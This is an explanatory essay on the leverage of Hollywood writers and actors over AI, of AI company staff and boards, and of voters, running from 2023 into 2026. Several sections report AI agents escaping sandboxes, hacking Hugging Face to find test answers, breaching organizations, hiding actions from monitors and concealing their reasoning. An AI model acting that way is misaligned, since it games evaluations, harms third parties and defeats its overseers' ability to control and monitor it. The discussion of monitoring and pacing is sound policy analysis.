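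Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax AI use before they lose interest in doing so. They propose a surcharge on the text that AI systems process and produce, collected in the country where the customer is, so that countries without AI companies would also receive some of the money. The tax would replace lost revenue, but it would not give a ruler a new reason to spend it on the public. Voters would have to write an obligation to do so into the law while politicians still need them. Alaskans wrote such a protection for the fund in 1976 but failed to do so for the dividend.

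## The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 and the contracts that followed

On May 2, 2023, about 11,500 American film and television writers began a 148-day strike. Their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), was bargaining with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios and streaming services. The writers wanted higher pay, more of the streaming income and a minimum number of writers on each television show. They also wanted limits on generative AI, software that produces text or images on request. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier, and Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*, a law firm's guide to the dispute, lists AI as a major factor in the strike. The writers made their demands while employers still needed their work, unlike the handloom weavers of the 1830s.

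### What the writers won on AI

The guild initially demanded that studios not use AI to write or rewrite scripts, not treat its output as source material, and not train it on members' scripts. The AMPTP rejected all three demands and offered a yearly meeting about new technology. After the strike, the law firm McGuireWoods judged the guild "tentatively successful" on AI, which is fair for the first two demands but too generous for the third.

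Under the 2023 contract, AI is not a "writer" and nothing it produces is "literary material", the contract's term for scripts, outlines and similar work. This definition affects pay because the first writer of a screenplay earns more than someone who rewrites it, and because credits determine residuals, the payments writers receive when a film or episode is shown again. Suppose a first draft costs $100,000 and a rewrite $40,000. Without the rule, a studio could have ChatGPT produce a poor first draft, hire a writer to fix it, and save $60,000. But as the Writers Guild of America's *Know Your Rights* explains, a writer who receives an AI screenplay now counts as its first writer and earns the full fee. The studio can still generate drafts, but this doesn't reduce the fee. The rule works much like Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's tax on automated jobs, except that the money goes to the writer.

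Under the 2023 Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), the Writers Guild of America's main contract, a writer may use AI if the company consents, but the company can't require it. The company must also tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI. The two sides didn't settle whether AI may be trained on writers' work. According to the guild's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA*, the guild only reserved the right to argue that the contract or other law forbids it. Studios usually own the scripts they commission, so an individual writer often has no right to refuse to let them be used for training.

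### Actors and their digital replicas

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike on July 14, 2023, for 118 days. Many actors feared digital replicas, which are computer copies of a person's face, body or voice that can be used to create performances the person never gave. The union accused the studios of wanting to scan background actors for one day's pay and reuse the scans forever, but the studios' bargaining group, the AMPTP, denied this.

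The 2023 contract lets the employer own a replica it makes from an actor's work on a film. But according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024), the employer needs the actor's consent to use the replica and usually has to pay again. The employer must also describe how it intends to use the replica, and it can't hide the request for consent in fine print.

This right is weaker than it sounds for an actor who is easy to replace. SAG-AFTRA confirmed in its *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* that producers can make scanning a condition of the job. A background actor who refuses can expect to be replaced, while a star would probably keep the part.

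### Why a united strike raises pay

A simple formula shows where the strikers' leverage came from. Each side starts from its outside option, what it would get if the talks failed, and the two sides split evenly whatever they gain by agreeing:

wage = worker's outside option + ½ × (joint output − both outside options)

Suppose a writer and a studio can produce 100 together and the writer could earn 20 elsewhere.

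| Studio's outside option | Gain from agreeing | Writer's wage | Studio keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

The writer does the same work in every row, but her pay falls by 1 for every 2 the studio could earn without her. If the studio could earn more than 80 without her, it would not hire her at any wage she would accept.

The even split assumes equal bargaining power, meaning that neither side is more patient or better able to survive a long dispute. Studios with other income can probably wait longer than writers with rent to pay, so the even split may overstate the writers' share. If the writer got only a quarter of the gain, her wage in the top row would be 40 instead of 60.

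A writer who bargains alone is close to the bottom row even without AI. If an equally good writer would do the job for 25, the studio's outside option is 75 and the first writer's wage is 22.5. When every writer strikes, the studio can't hire the rival either, and has to rely on old films, finished episodes and unscripted shows. AI could give the studio an alternative again. If AI scripts left it with 80 after all costs, even a strike by every writer could not raise the wage above 20.

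In 2023 hardly anyone thought ChatGPT could write a script worth filming, so it did little to help the studios manage without writers. The writers got rules on AI before studios could use it to break a strike. They had to fight for those rules partly because studios dislike making commitments about technology they haven't used yet. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* describes this reluctance as a cause of the deadlock that year.

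The formula doesn't explain why the strike lasted so long. If both sides had known each other's outside options, they could have calculated the result in April and avoided five months of losses. Each side presumably hoped the other would run out of money or give in first. The writers were on strike alone for 73 days, about half the strike, before the actors joined them. The actors' strike stopped studios from filming scripts they already had, and the writers reached a deal on September 24. The timing suggests the actors helped, but the studios' stock of finished shows was also running down.

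Employers can also threaten to replace workers with AI, whether or not it is good enough to do their jobs. The Journal's *Irish writers allegedly told they could be replaced by ChatGPT* reports a claim by the Writers' Guild of Ireland that a producer, in a dispute over a feature film, told writers they could be replaced as creative consultants because ChatGPT could complete key parts of the script. Even if the producer was bluffing, writers who believed the threat might have settled for less.

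### What one person could do

One writer's decision to strike made almost no difference to the studios, but it meant months of lost pay for that writer. The guild solved part of this collective action problem. Nearly 98 percent of the members who voted had authorized the strike, so members knew that others were likely to join. The guild could discipline members who wrote for a struck company, and it offered loans to those who ran short of money. But writers would get the same contract whether or not they picketed, so the guild still relied on volunteers for the picket lines.

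In the first weeks, some of those volunteer writers stopped individual shoots by picketing in small groups before dawn, because truck drivers and crew members from other unions refused to cross the line. A dozen people could stop a studio's filming for a day this way, but only because the studio also needed the drivers.

The talk show host Drew Barrymore could weaken the strike more than most writers could strengthen it, because CBS could not easily have made *The Drew Barrymore Show* with somebody else. In September 2023 she announced that the show would return without its writers. After a week of pickets and public criticism she changed her mind, and other daytime shows then postponed their own returns.

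Writers can also try to withhold their scripts from AI. In October 2026 the guild's eastern branch began giving members free software for this purpose. According to TheWrap's *WGAE Partners With AI-Shielding Tool Cloak*, it makes a document unreadable to most AI models but not to people. The software may protect a new script that a writer sends to an agent, but it can't remove older scripts from models already trained on them. Even if it works perfectly, withholding one script won't make much difference to a model trained on thousands of others.

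### Fewer jobs after the strike

The strike did not protect writers from a steep fall in work. By the guild's count, television writing jobs fell 42 percent between the 2022–23 season and the next, to about 1,800. That one-year drop exaggerates the lasting loss, because the strike delayed many shows. But writers were still affected in 2026. The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* attributes a reduction in jobs to an "industry contraction," and in November 2026 the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood’s microdrama boom reaches a milestone as Writers Guild welcomes full-time staff* reported that many Hollywood writers were struggling to find work.

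Most of the decline probably has little to do with AI. Streaming companies had spent heavily to attract subscribers, but from 2022 their investors wanted profits instead. The television network FX counted about 600 scripted American series in 2022 and 516 in 2023, a drop that reduced the need for writers before AI could write a usable episode.

AI could still have eliminated some jobs indirectly, since a writer who works faster with it leaves less work for others. In the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood warned young screenwriters about AI* (2026), Dara Resnik, a veteran television writer, calls AI use among screenwriters "pervasive" and says most people in the business are afraid to admit it. She uses it to develop her own projects but not for work a company has hired her to do. In Ireland, 80 percent of writers told their guild that they never use AI. If Resnik is right about the fear of admitting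 it, surveys will understate the number of users. Neither her impression nor the Irish figure shows how many jobs have disappeared.

Writers face a collective action problem here too. A writer who quietly uses AI may finish sooner and win the next job, but if most writers do so, studios learn that they need fewer writers. The 2023 contract stops companies from forcing writers to use AI, but it does little about competition among writers.

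Some new work has appeared in microdramas, very short serials that people watch on their phones. DramaWave, a Chinese company, employs 27 writers, who joined the guild in November 2026. The company quickly recognized the union, and the writers want limits on AI in their first contract. But 27 jobs are far fewer than the roughly 1,300 television jobs that disappeared in the 2023–24 season.

### The contracts of 2026

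In April 2026, the writers and studios agreed on a new contract without a strike, after roughly three weeks of negotiation (Fortune, 2026). It runs until May 1, 2030, a year longer than usual. All the AI rules from 2023 remain in force, but the writers gained little beyond them. A company that licenses scripts for AI training must now notify the guild and, if asked, meet to discuss the license, including any payment to writers.

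The Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026) requires notice to the guild only when an unaffiliated company pays for the license and uses the scripts to train a commercial system open to the public. A studio that trains its own private model on its scripts does not have to notify the guild under this clause. Writers have no right to payment and still can't veto a license.

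The writers' main concern in 2026 was health insurance. Fewer jobs meant lower contributions to the guild's health fund, while medical costs kept rising. The guild expects the contract to bring the fund at least $321 million more over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. The guild's negotiators accepted a four-year term to get this money, according to the Writers Guild of America's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. Most minimum pay rates will rise by 10.9 percent over the four years, compared with 13 percent over the three years of the previous contract. Higher inflation in 2023 partly explains the difference, but the smaller raise also fits the formula, since a writer with less work available has a worse outside option.

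The actors won more on AI. The main changes appear in Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026):

| Use of AI | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica dubs an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that begin filming from July 2027 |
| Producer uses a replica it did not make | Consent needed, pay negotiable | At least the day rate, and residuals where an actor would get them |
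| Wholly synthetic performer takes a human role | Producer must notify the union and bargain | Producer must also show "significant additional value" |
| Replica works during a strike | No specific rule | Not allowed where the actor's consent is required and the actor could refuse to work |

A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that does not copy any particular actor. The best known is Tilly Norwood. The actors' union had considered demanding a "Tilly Tax", under which a producer using such a performer would pay into a fund what a human would have earned. Studio sources told TheWrap that the AMPTP would not consider it, because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

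The compromise depends on the phrase "significant additional value", which the two sides left undefined. A producer has to show that the synthetic performer adds something that neither a human nor a human's digital replica could. If the union disagrees, it can go to an arbitrator, who may award more than a human would have been paid. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month and thinks the delay and uncertainty will put producers off. He may be right at first, but a few rulings in the producers' favor would remove much of the uncertainty. Members approved the contract with 91.4 percent in favor, Screen Daily reported.

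### Whether the contracts can outlast the leverage

If AI learns in 2028 to write scripts worth filming, the studios will still have to follow the writers' contract until May 2030. The cotton weavers who went on strike in 1808 got only promises of higher rates, which employers soon broke. A modern union can take a broken contract to arbitration, which requires far less bargaining power than winning the contract did. Arbitration still takes money and attention, and a union with fewer working members collects less in dues.

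The writers' contract mostly controls how studios treat the writers they hire, and studios remain free to hire fewer. The main exception is its staffing rules. The 2023 contract set minimum sizes for most television writing staffs, and the 2026 contract requires more shows to keep two writers, besides the head writer, during production. These rules apply only to series that studios choose to make. Companies outside the agreement could also sell shows to studios, much as Manchester manufacturers undersold the silk weavers who had kept machines out.

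A longer contract suits workers who expect their leverage to shrink, because it delays the next negotiation. But contracts like these normally rule out strikes until they expire. If studios find a use for AI that nobody foresaw in 2026, the writers can raise it at the twice-yearly meetings on AI, though they may have to wait until 2030 to strike over it.

The ban on using digital replicas during a strike shows how hard it is for a contract to preserve workers' leverage. By agreeing to it, the studios gave up some of their ability to keep producing without actors during the next dispute. But the actors' contract expires on June 30, 2030, and a strike over its successor would probably begin after that. US labor law generally keeps an expired contract's terms in force only until negotiations deadlock, so the ban could lapse during that strike. The ban also covers only replicas of real actors,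 so studios could argue that they can still use Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character.

Copyright law gives the writers some protection that doesn't depend on a strike. The US Copyright Office refuses to register works without a human author, and a studio that can't copyright a script has a harder time stopping others from copying it. Studios therefore have a reason to keep people involved even if AI can do the writing. But they may not need many, because one writer who substantially reworks AI drafts can supply the human authorship for scripts that once took a whole staff to write.

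## Employees and boards inside AI companies

The Hollywood unions bargained over how studios may use AI, but they had no say in how quickly it improves. The people closest to decisions about that pace work at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, or sit on their boards. They know what the newest models can do and have skills that rivals compete for, and directors also vote on who runs the company. Since 2018 they have tried writing open letters, resigning and dismissing a chief executive, with very uneven results.

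### Google's weapons pledge

In 2017 Google began helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". More than 4,000 eventually signed, about 5 percent of the workforce, and roughly a dozen employees resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons, along with surveillance that violates international norms.

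Google could easily afford to give in. It said the contract was worth $9 million, and its parent company's revenue was more than $100 billion a year, though leaked emails showed that managers hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year. Google was also competing for machine learning researchers who could choose between employers. The letter probably worked because offending them would have cost Google more than the contract was worth. No single signature mattered, and the signers had leverage only because Google needed their work.

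The Pentagon found other suppliers. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work, and by 2025 its Maven contract was worth up to about $1.3 billion. The employees had changed Google's actions without much effect on the military's.

Google's pledge lasted until February 2025, when the company deleted the passage on weapons and surveillance. Two executives said that democracies should lead in AI at a time of global competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to defense work by then, so Google was the only one still holding back. Its staff had also become easier to ignore. Google's parent cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government. The Hollywood writers can take a studio to arbitration if it breaks their AI rules, but Google's employees had only a published policy,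 which the company could rewrite at any time.

### OpenAI's board and staff in November 2023

OpenAI's directors controlled a business but, unlike most boards, had no duty to maximize profit for anyone. The founders set up OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Training large models proved too expensive for donors, so in 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, but Microsoft still committed about $13 billion.

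On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, so the dismissal needed all four votes. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, cast one of those votes, and without it Altman would have stayed.

His influence lasted about three days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman was back within five days, and only one of the four directors who had voted against him kept a seat.

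In the bargaining formula's terms, Microsoft had given the staff an excellent outside option by offering all of them jobs, while the board's outside option was a company with no employees. The collective action problem hardly arose, because once most colleagues had signed, signing had no downside and refusing might have been awkward. Many employees also had a financial motive, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, and the directors barely explained their decision, so the staff had little reason to side with them.

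The founders had given the board its power so that it could overrule commercial interests, and the employees made that power useless. A law firm that reviewed the episode blamed a breakdown in trust and found no dispute over the safety or pace of OpenAI's work, so this may not have been a defeat for safety. But the episode shows that workers with strong leverage won't necessarily use it to slow anything down.

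### The "right to warn" and the resignations of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. He expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. In May the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had given other departing employees the same choice. Within days Altman apologized, and OpenAI released former staff from these agreements and promised not to take back vested shares.

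In June, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and six signed anonymously. The signers wanted AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and outside experts, and not punish people who went public if that failed. OpenAI had already agreed to drop its non-criticism agreements before the letter appeared, but companies did not adopt the other demands. In 2025 California gave some employees of frontier AI companies legal protection when they report catastrophic risks.

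Kokotajlo's refusal almost certainly mattered more than his signature on the letter. He had already quit, so OpenAI no longer needed his work, but he had information that a journalist could check and was willing to lose money. The company also hoped to recruit people who would read about his refusal. Vox's documents accounted for much of the remaining effect.

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led a safety team together, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," then moved to Anthropic. OpenAI dissolved the team. The resignations drew attention to the problem but did not restore the team or the computing power.

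### The structure nobody had asked for

In December 2024 OpenAI's board proposed to give up the nonprofit's control of its for-profit subsidiary. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, and the nonprofit would receive shares in return. Investors had pressed for ordinary shares with no cap on returns. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that had agreed to invest tens of billions of dollars, could reduce that to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

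Twelve former employees filed a brief supporting a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owned a rival company. Other former employees joined academics and charities in asking the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, to stop the plan. Both officials supervise charities in their states. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. They let a revised plan go ahead that October.

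| Party | What it wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Founders, 2015 | A nonprofit with no need for profit | A nonprofit that appoints the board of a company then worth $500 billion |
| Directors, 2023 | A different chief executive | Altman's return, and the loss of three of their four seats |
| Investors | Shares without caps or nonprofit control | Shares without caps, but with nonprofit control |
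| Attorneys general | Protection for the charity's assets and purpose | About 26 percent of the shares for the charity, and conditions on safety |

In this deal, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its right to all profits above the investors' caps. Those profits could have been enormous if AI replaced most human work. The Foundation holds about 26 percent of the new company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model, and directors must put the mission first in decisions about safety and security.

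The two attorneys general had leverage because investors wanted a legally secure deal and either official could have gone to court to block it. Neither the officials nor the former employees had to be useful to OpenAI as workers, although the former employees knew enough about the company to make a persuasive case. But the result is weaker than its legal terms suggest. Nearly the same people sat on both boards at first, and the 2023 crisis had already shown that a legal right to dismiss Altman meant little when the staff united to oppose his dismissal.

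### The letter of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and passed 1,200 a day later. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They explained that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. This is the same collective action problem that makes firms automate even when all their owners would rather not.

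The statement had fewer signatories than the Maven letter, but many were far more senior. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders, as well as Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI. Both companies endorsed the 2026 statement, joining their employees in petitioning a government. The Maven letter had been a petition from Google's staff to their own employer in 2018.

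That much agreement was possible because the signers asked for little. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that they asked for preparations to slow down later, so people could sign without wanting a slowdown now. The Decoder reports that one signer from Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking. An OpenAI researcher signed but hoped the rules would not become excessive.

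The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked another company (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The organizers had probably started collecting signatures before the news broke, since more than a thousand people had signed by launch and the text is about automating AI research. The news must have helped them. Altman said in a podcast on the day of the letter that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

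### What stopped training in 2026

The hacked company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to The Decoder, which based its report on OpenAI's account, the models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the test answers. Hundreds of agents took part. The table lists what people said and did that summer and autumn alongside the incidents and pauses.

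| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 28 | AI company employees publish their letter |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organizations during faulty tests |
| August 18 | OpenAI says it has paused some training for two weeks |
| August 26 | METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports on the Hugging Face attack |
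| August 31 | Anthropic says it has paused its riskier training for several weeks |
| Early September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| September 12 | Amodei publishes his essay |
| September 20 | An OpenAI model gets onto the internet during training, and a second pause begins |
| October 1 | OpenAI resumes training |
| November 30 | Amodei announces that Anthropic has delayed its next model |

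*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the August pause to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The letter's signers had not asked any company to stop training, and without the attack OpenAI would have had no obvious reason to stop that month. The letter may still have made the pause easier to announce, especially since two of OpenAI's research leaders had signed it.

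The September pause is even harder to credit to the letter or the essay. Altman had endorsed Amodei's call for slower development, yet OpenAI stopped training its most capable models only after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, the company then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of their own restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI resumed training after these repairs, 11 days into the pause, which Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* confirms, citing the company's statement.

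Coxon's resignation may also have made it harder for AI company leaders to stay quiet about slowing development. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes how METR's findings alarmed him and how he resigned days later with a widely shared warning that some researchers thought their products might wipe out humanity. Amodei and Altman both backed slower development soon afterward. Altman had already talked about it in July, and Pachocki called for an industry slowdown on September 6, as Constantin (2026) reports in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, so Coxon didn't introduce the idea to them.

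In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind because AI had begun to help build its successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of more capable misaligned agents might do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet. He doesn't cite Coxon or pressure from his staff as a reason, though he uses the letter's phrase and links to the letter. An executive who had given in to pressure might not say so, but his account fits the dates.

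The essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier AI company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed. But Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's leader dismissed the proposal as part of a "Cold War playbook".

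### Anthropic's delay and the releases that continued

Anthropic says no incident prompted its latest delay, unlike the earlier pauses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that companies must slow down enough to work safely, but that a total halt is neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable moved to security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees are to follow. Smaller research projects continued.

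This is the best evidence from 2026 that a person, rather than an accident, slowed AI development. But that person was a chief executive, and he also had commercial reasons. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the skeptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and had said there that the reason was to protect the model from theft. A company about to sell shares has an interest in guarding its most valuable asset and in looking responsible. Outsiders never saw the original November date and can't check the new one. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

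Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes that AI might need six more generations to become dangerously capable. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. These totals are upper limits, because older models can continue the research during each wait. In September, Amodei had hoped to gain "even an extra year or two", far more than the voluntary waits would add.

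The companies kept releasing models throughout the autumn. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, then paused further frontier releases until it could better detect misuse. *AI #196*, by thezvi, mentions new versions of OpenAI's Astra and Sol models and Google's Gemini Neon. Google has released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's plan. The delays could still affect next year's models, but nobody outside the companies can yet measure any effect on capabilities.

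NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and complained that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow similar standards. On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman had already discussed three industry pacing proposals with his staff. By early December the companies had not announced a common limit. The US and China had set up a hotline for AI incidents, which is a small part of what the July letter requested.

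### Would someone else have done the job?

Employees who worry about their company's work often hear that quitting is pointless because the company will hire someone else. If a researcher would have stayed three more years and the company finds an equally good replacement in three months, it loses about 8 percent of the work she would have done. If the replacement cares less about safety, her leaving may make things worse.

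The same reasoning weakens the case for staying. If a replacement would do the safety work as well as she does, she adds little by staying, apart from sparing the company three months' delay. Staying matters when she would push for something her replacement wouldn't and the people in charge might listen. So the decision depends less on her skill than on how much her views differ from her replacement's, which she can judge only roughly.

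People who leave can also do things that a replacement can't undo. Kokotajlo helped free hundreds of former colleagues from their agreements, and Coxon reached a huge audience. They could do this partly because so few insiders speak openly. A tenth resignation with the same warning would probably get less attention. A large group is much harder to replace. If 700 people had left OpenAI in November 2023, the company would have collapsed before it could replace them.

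Leaving can also backfire. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, partly over its approach to safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic has published safety research and given up some revenue for caution, but it also became OpenAI's strongest rival. Its founders helped create the race they now want to slow, and Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He argues that Anthropic's influence over other companies outweighs this, which can't be tested because nobody knows how the last five years would have gone without Anthropic.

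Three OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, tried to change the company from inside. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, which lets people look for signs of deception. Hindustan Times reports that Balesni and others wanted AI companies to agree not to build models that hide this reasoning, and that he discussed the plan with a board member and a senior executive. After a news report that OpenAI's Astra model revealed less of its thinking, the company began looking for a leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside researcher.

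OpenAI fired all three safety researchers on October 1, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The company said they had broken rules on sensitive information and denied punishing them for raising concerns. The researchers deny leaking anything, and an outsider can't settle the dispute without the evidence. In an open letter quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, they warned that such dismissals were "chilling" the company's open culture. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outsiders.

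Two months later, OpenAI proposed that companies should have to show they can monitor their models before making them much more capable, according to NDTV Profit. That is close to what the three, who lost their jobs, had wanted. But Pachocki had also voiced concern about a race to build models that people can't monitor, so the company might have reached the same position without the three.

### When AI does the companies' own work

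Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work. Both figures are self-reported, and the second is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

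Other evidence supports this. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that AI produces most of the code at major AI companies, not only his own. OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every human workday in September, according to Constantin. The most useful check comes from METR, which works closely with Anthropic but has less reason to exaggerate than the companies do. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

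The 80 percent figure alone is a poor measure of employees' leverage. Engineers also decide what to build, review the code and work out why an experiment failed, and a company can't keep improving its models without this work. As long as that is true, AI may even increase the leverage of the people who remain, because losing a researcher who gets twice as much done with Claude means losing twice as much work.

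A researcher's leverage falls once AI can take over her projects. Suppose one in ten researchers quits, nobody picks up their projects, and the projects that Claude leads carry on unaffected. If people lead every project, the company loses 10 percent of its research. If Claude leads 26 percent of projects, the company loses 7.4 percent, and if Claude leads 90 percent, it loses only 1 percent. At present the loss would be larger than 7.4 percent, because Claude's projects need human supervisors too. A walkout on the scale threatened in November 2023 would still stop either company, but that threat depends on employees doing work that both companies are trying to automate.

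If AI did the research, this would also weaken Amodei's favorite way of influencing other companies. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and says that rivals almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates say what they think Anthropic wants to hear. Either way, rivals listen because they want to hire these people, and they would have less reason to listen if AI could do the work instead.

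Fewer human researchers would also mean fewer people to notice and report problems. Embedded evaluators could partly replace them, but their access is limited. Anthropic lets its staff share information with METR except in categories such as the design of its models, Hindustan Times reports, and OpenAI redacted some of what METR found there. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. Amodei wants Congress to require such evaluators at every frontier company. Evaluators with a legal right of entry could keep their access after a company stopped needing human researchers, whereas METR has access to Anthropic and OpenAI only because both companies agreed to it.

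## Voters, state AI laws and the 2026 US elections

A law that lets outside evaluators into AI companies would have to pass Congress. Voting is the most obvious source of influence for people whose work is no longer needed, because members of Congress still need their votes. The US elections of November 3, 2026 tested how well voting works when the public and large donors disagree. Most voters were worried about AI, while some of the industry's largest investors paid for campaigns against strict rules. Anthropic, however, helped pay for campaigns in favor of such rules.

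### What voters say they want

In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI will harm society more than it will help, NDTV Profit reports. The share was about six in ten in the AP Voter Poll, a survey of roughly 100,000 midterm voters, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). Voters can expect AI to do harm without wanting any particular law. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Gallup question closer to policy, in which 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules that make AI safe and protect data, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Mentioning this trade-off makes the answers more informative, but most respondents would not notice any loss from slower development.

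Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 survey in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid advancement meant to stay ahead of countries like China. They disagreed about who should oversee AI, with 28 percent choosing the tech industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. A legislator can therefore claim public support for almost any AI safety bill, while an opponent can reply that most voters would rather have someone else oversee AI.

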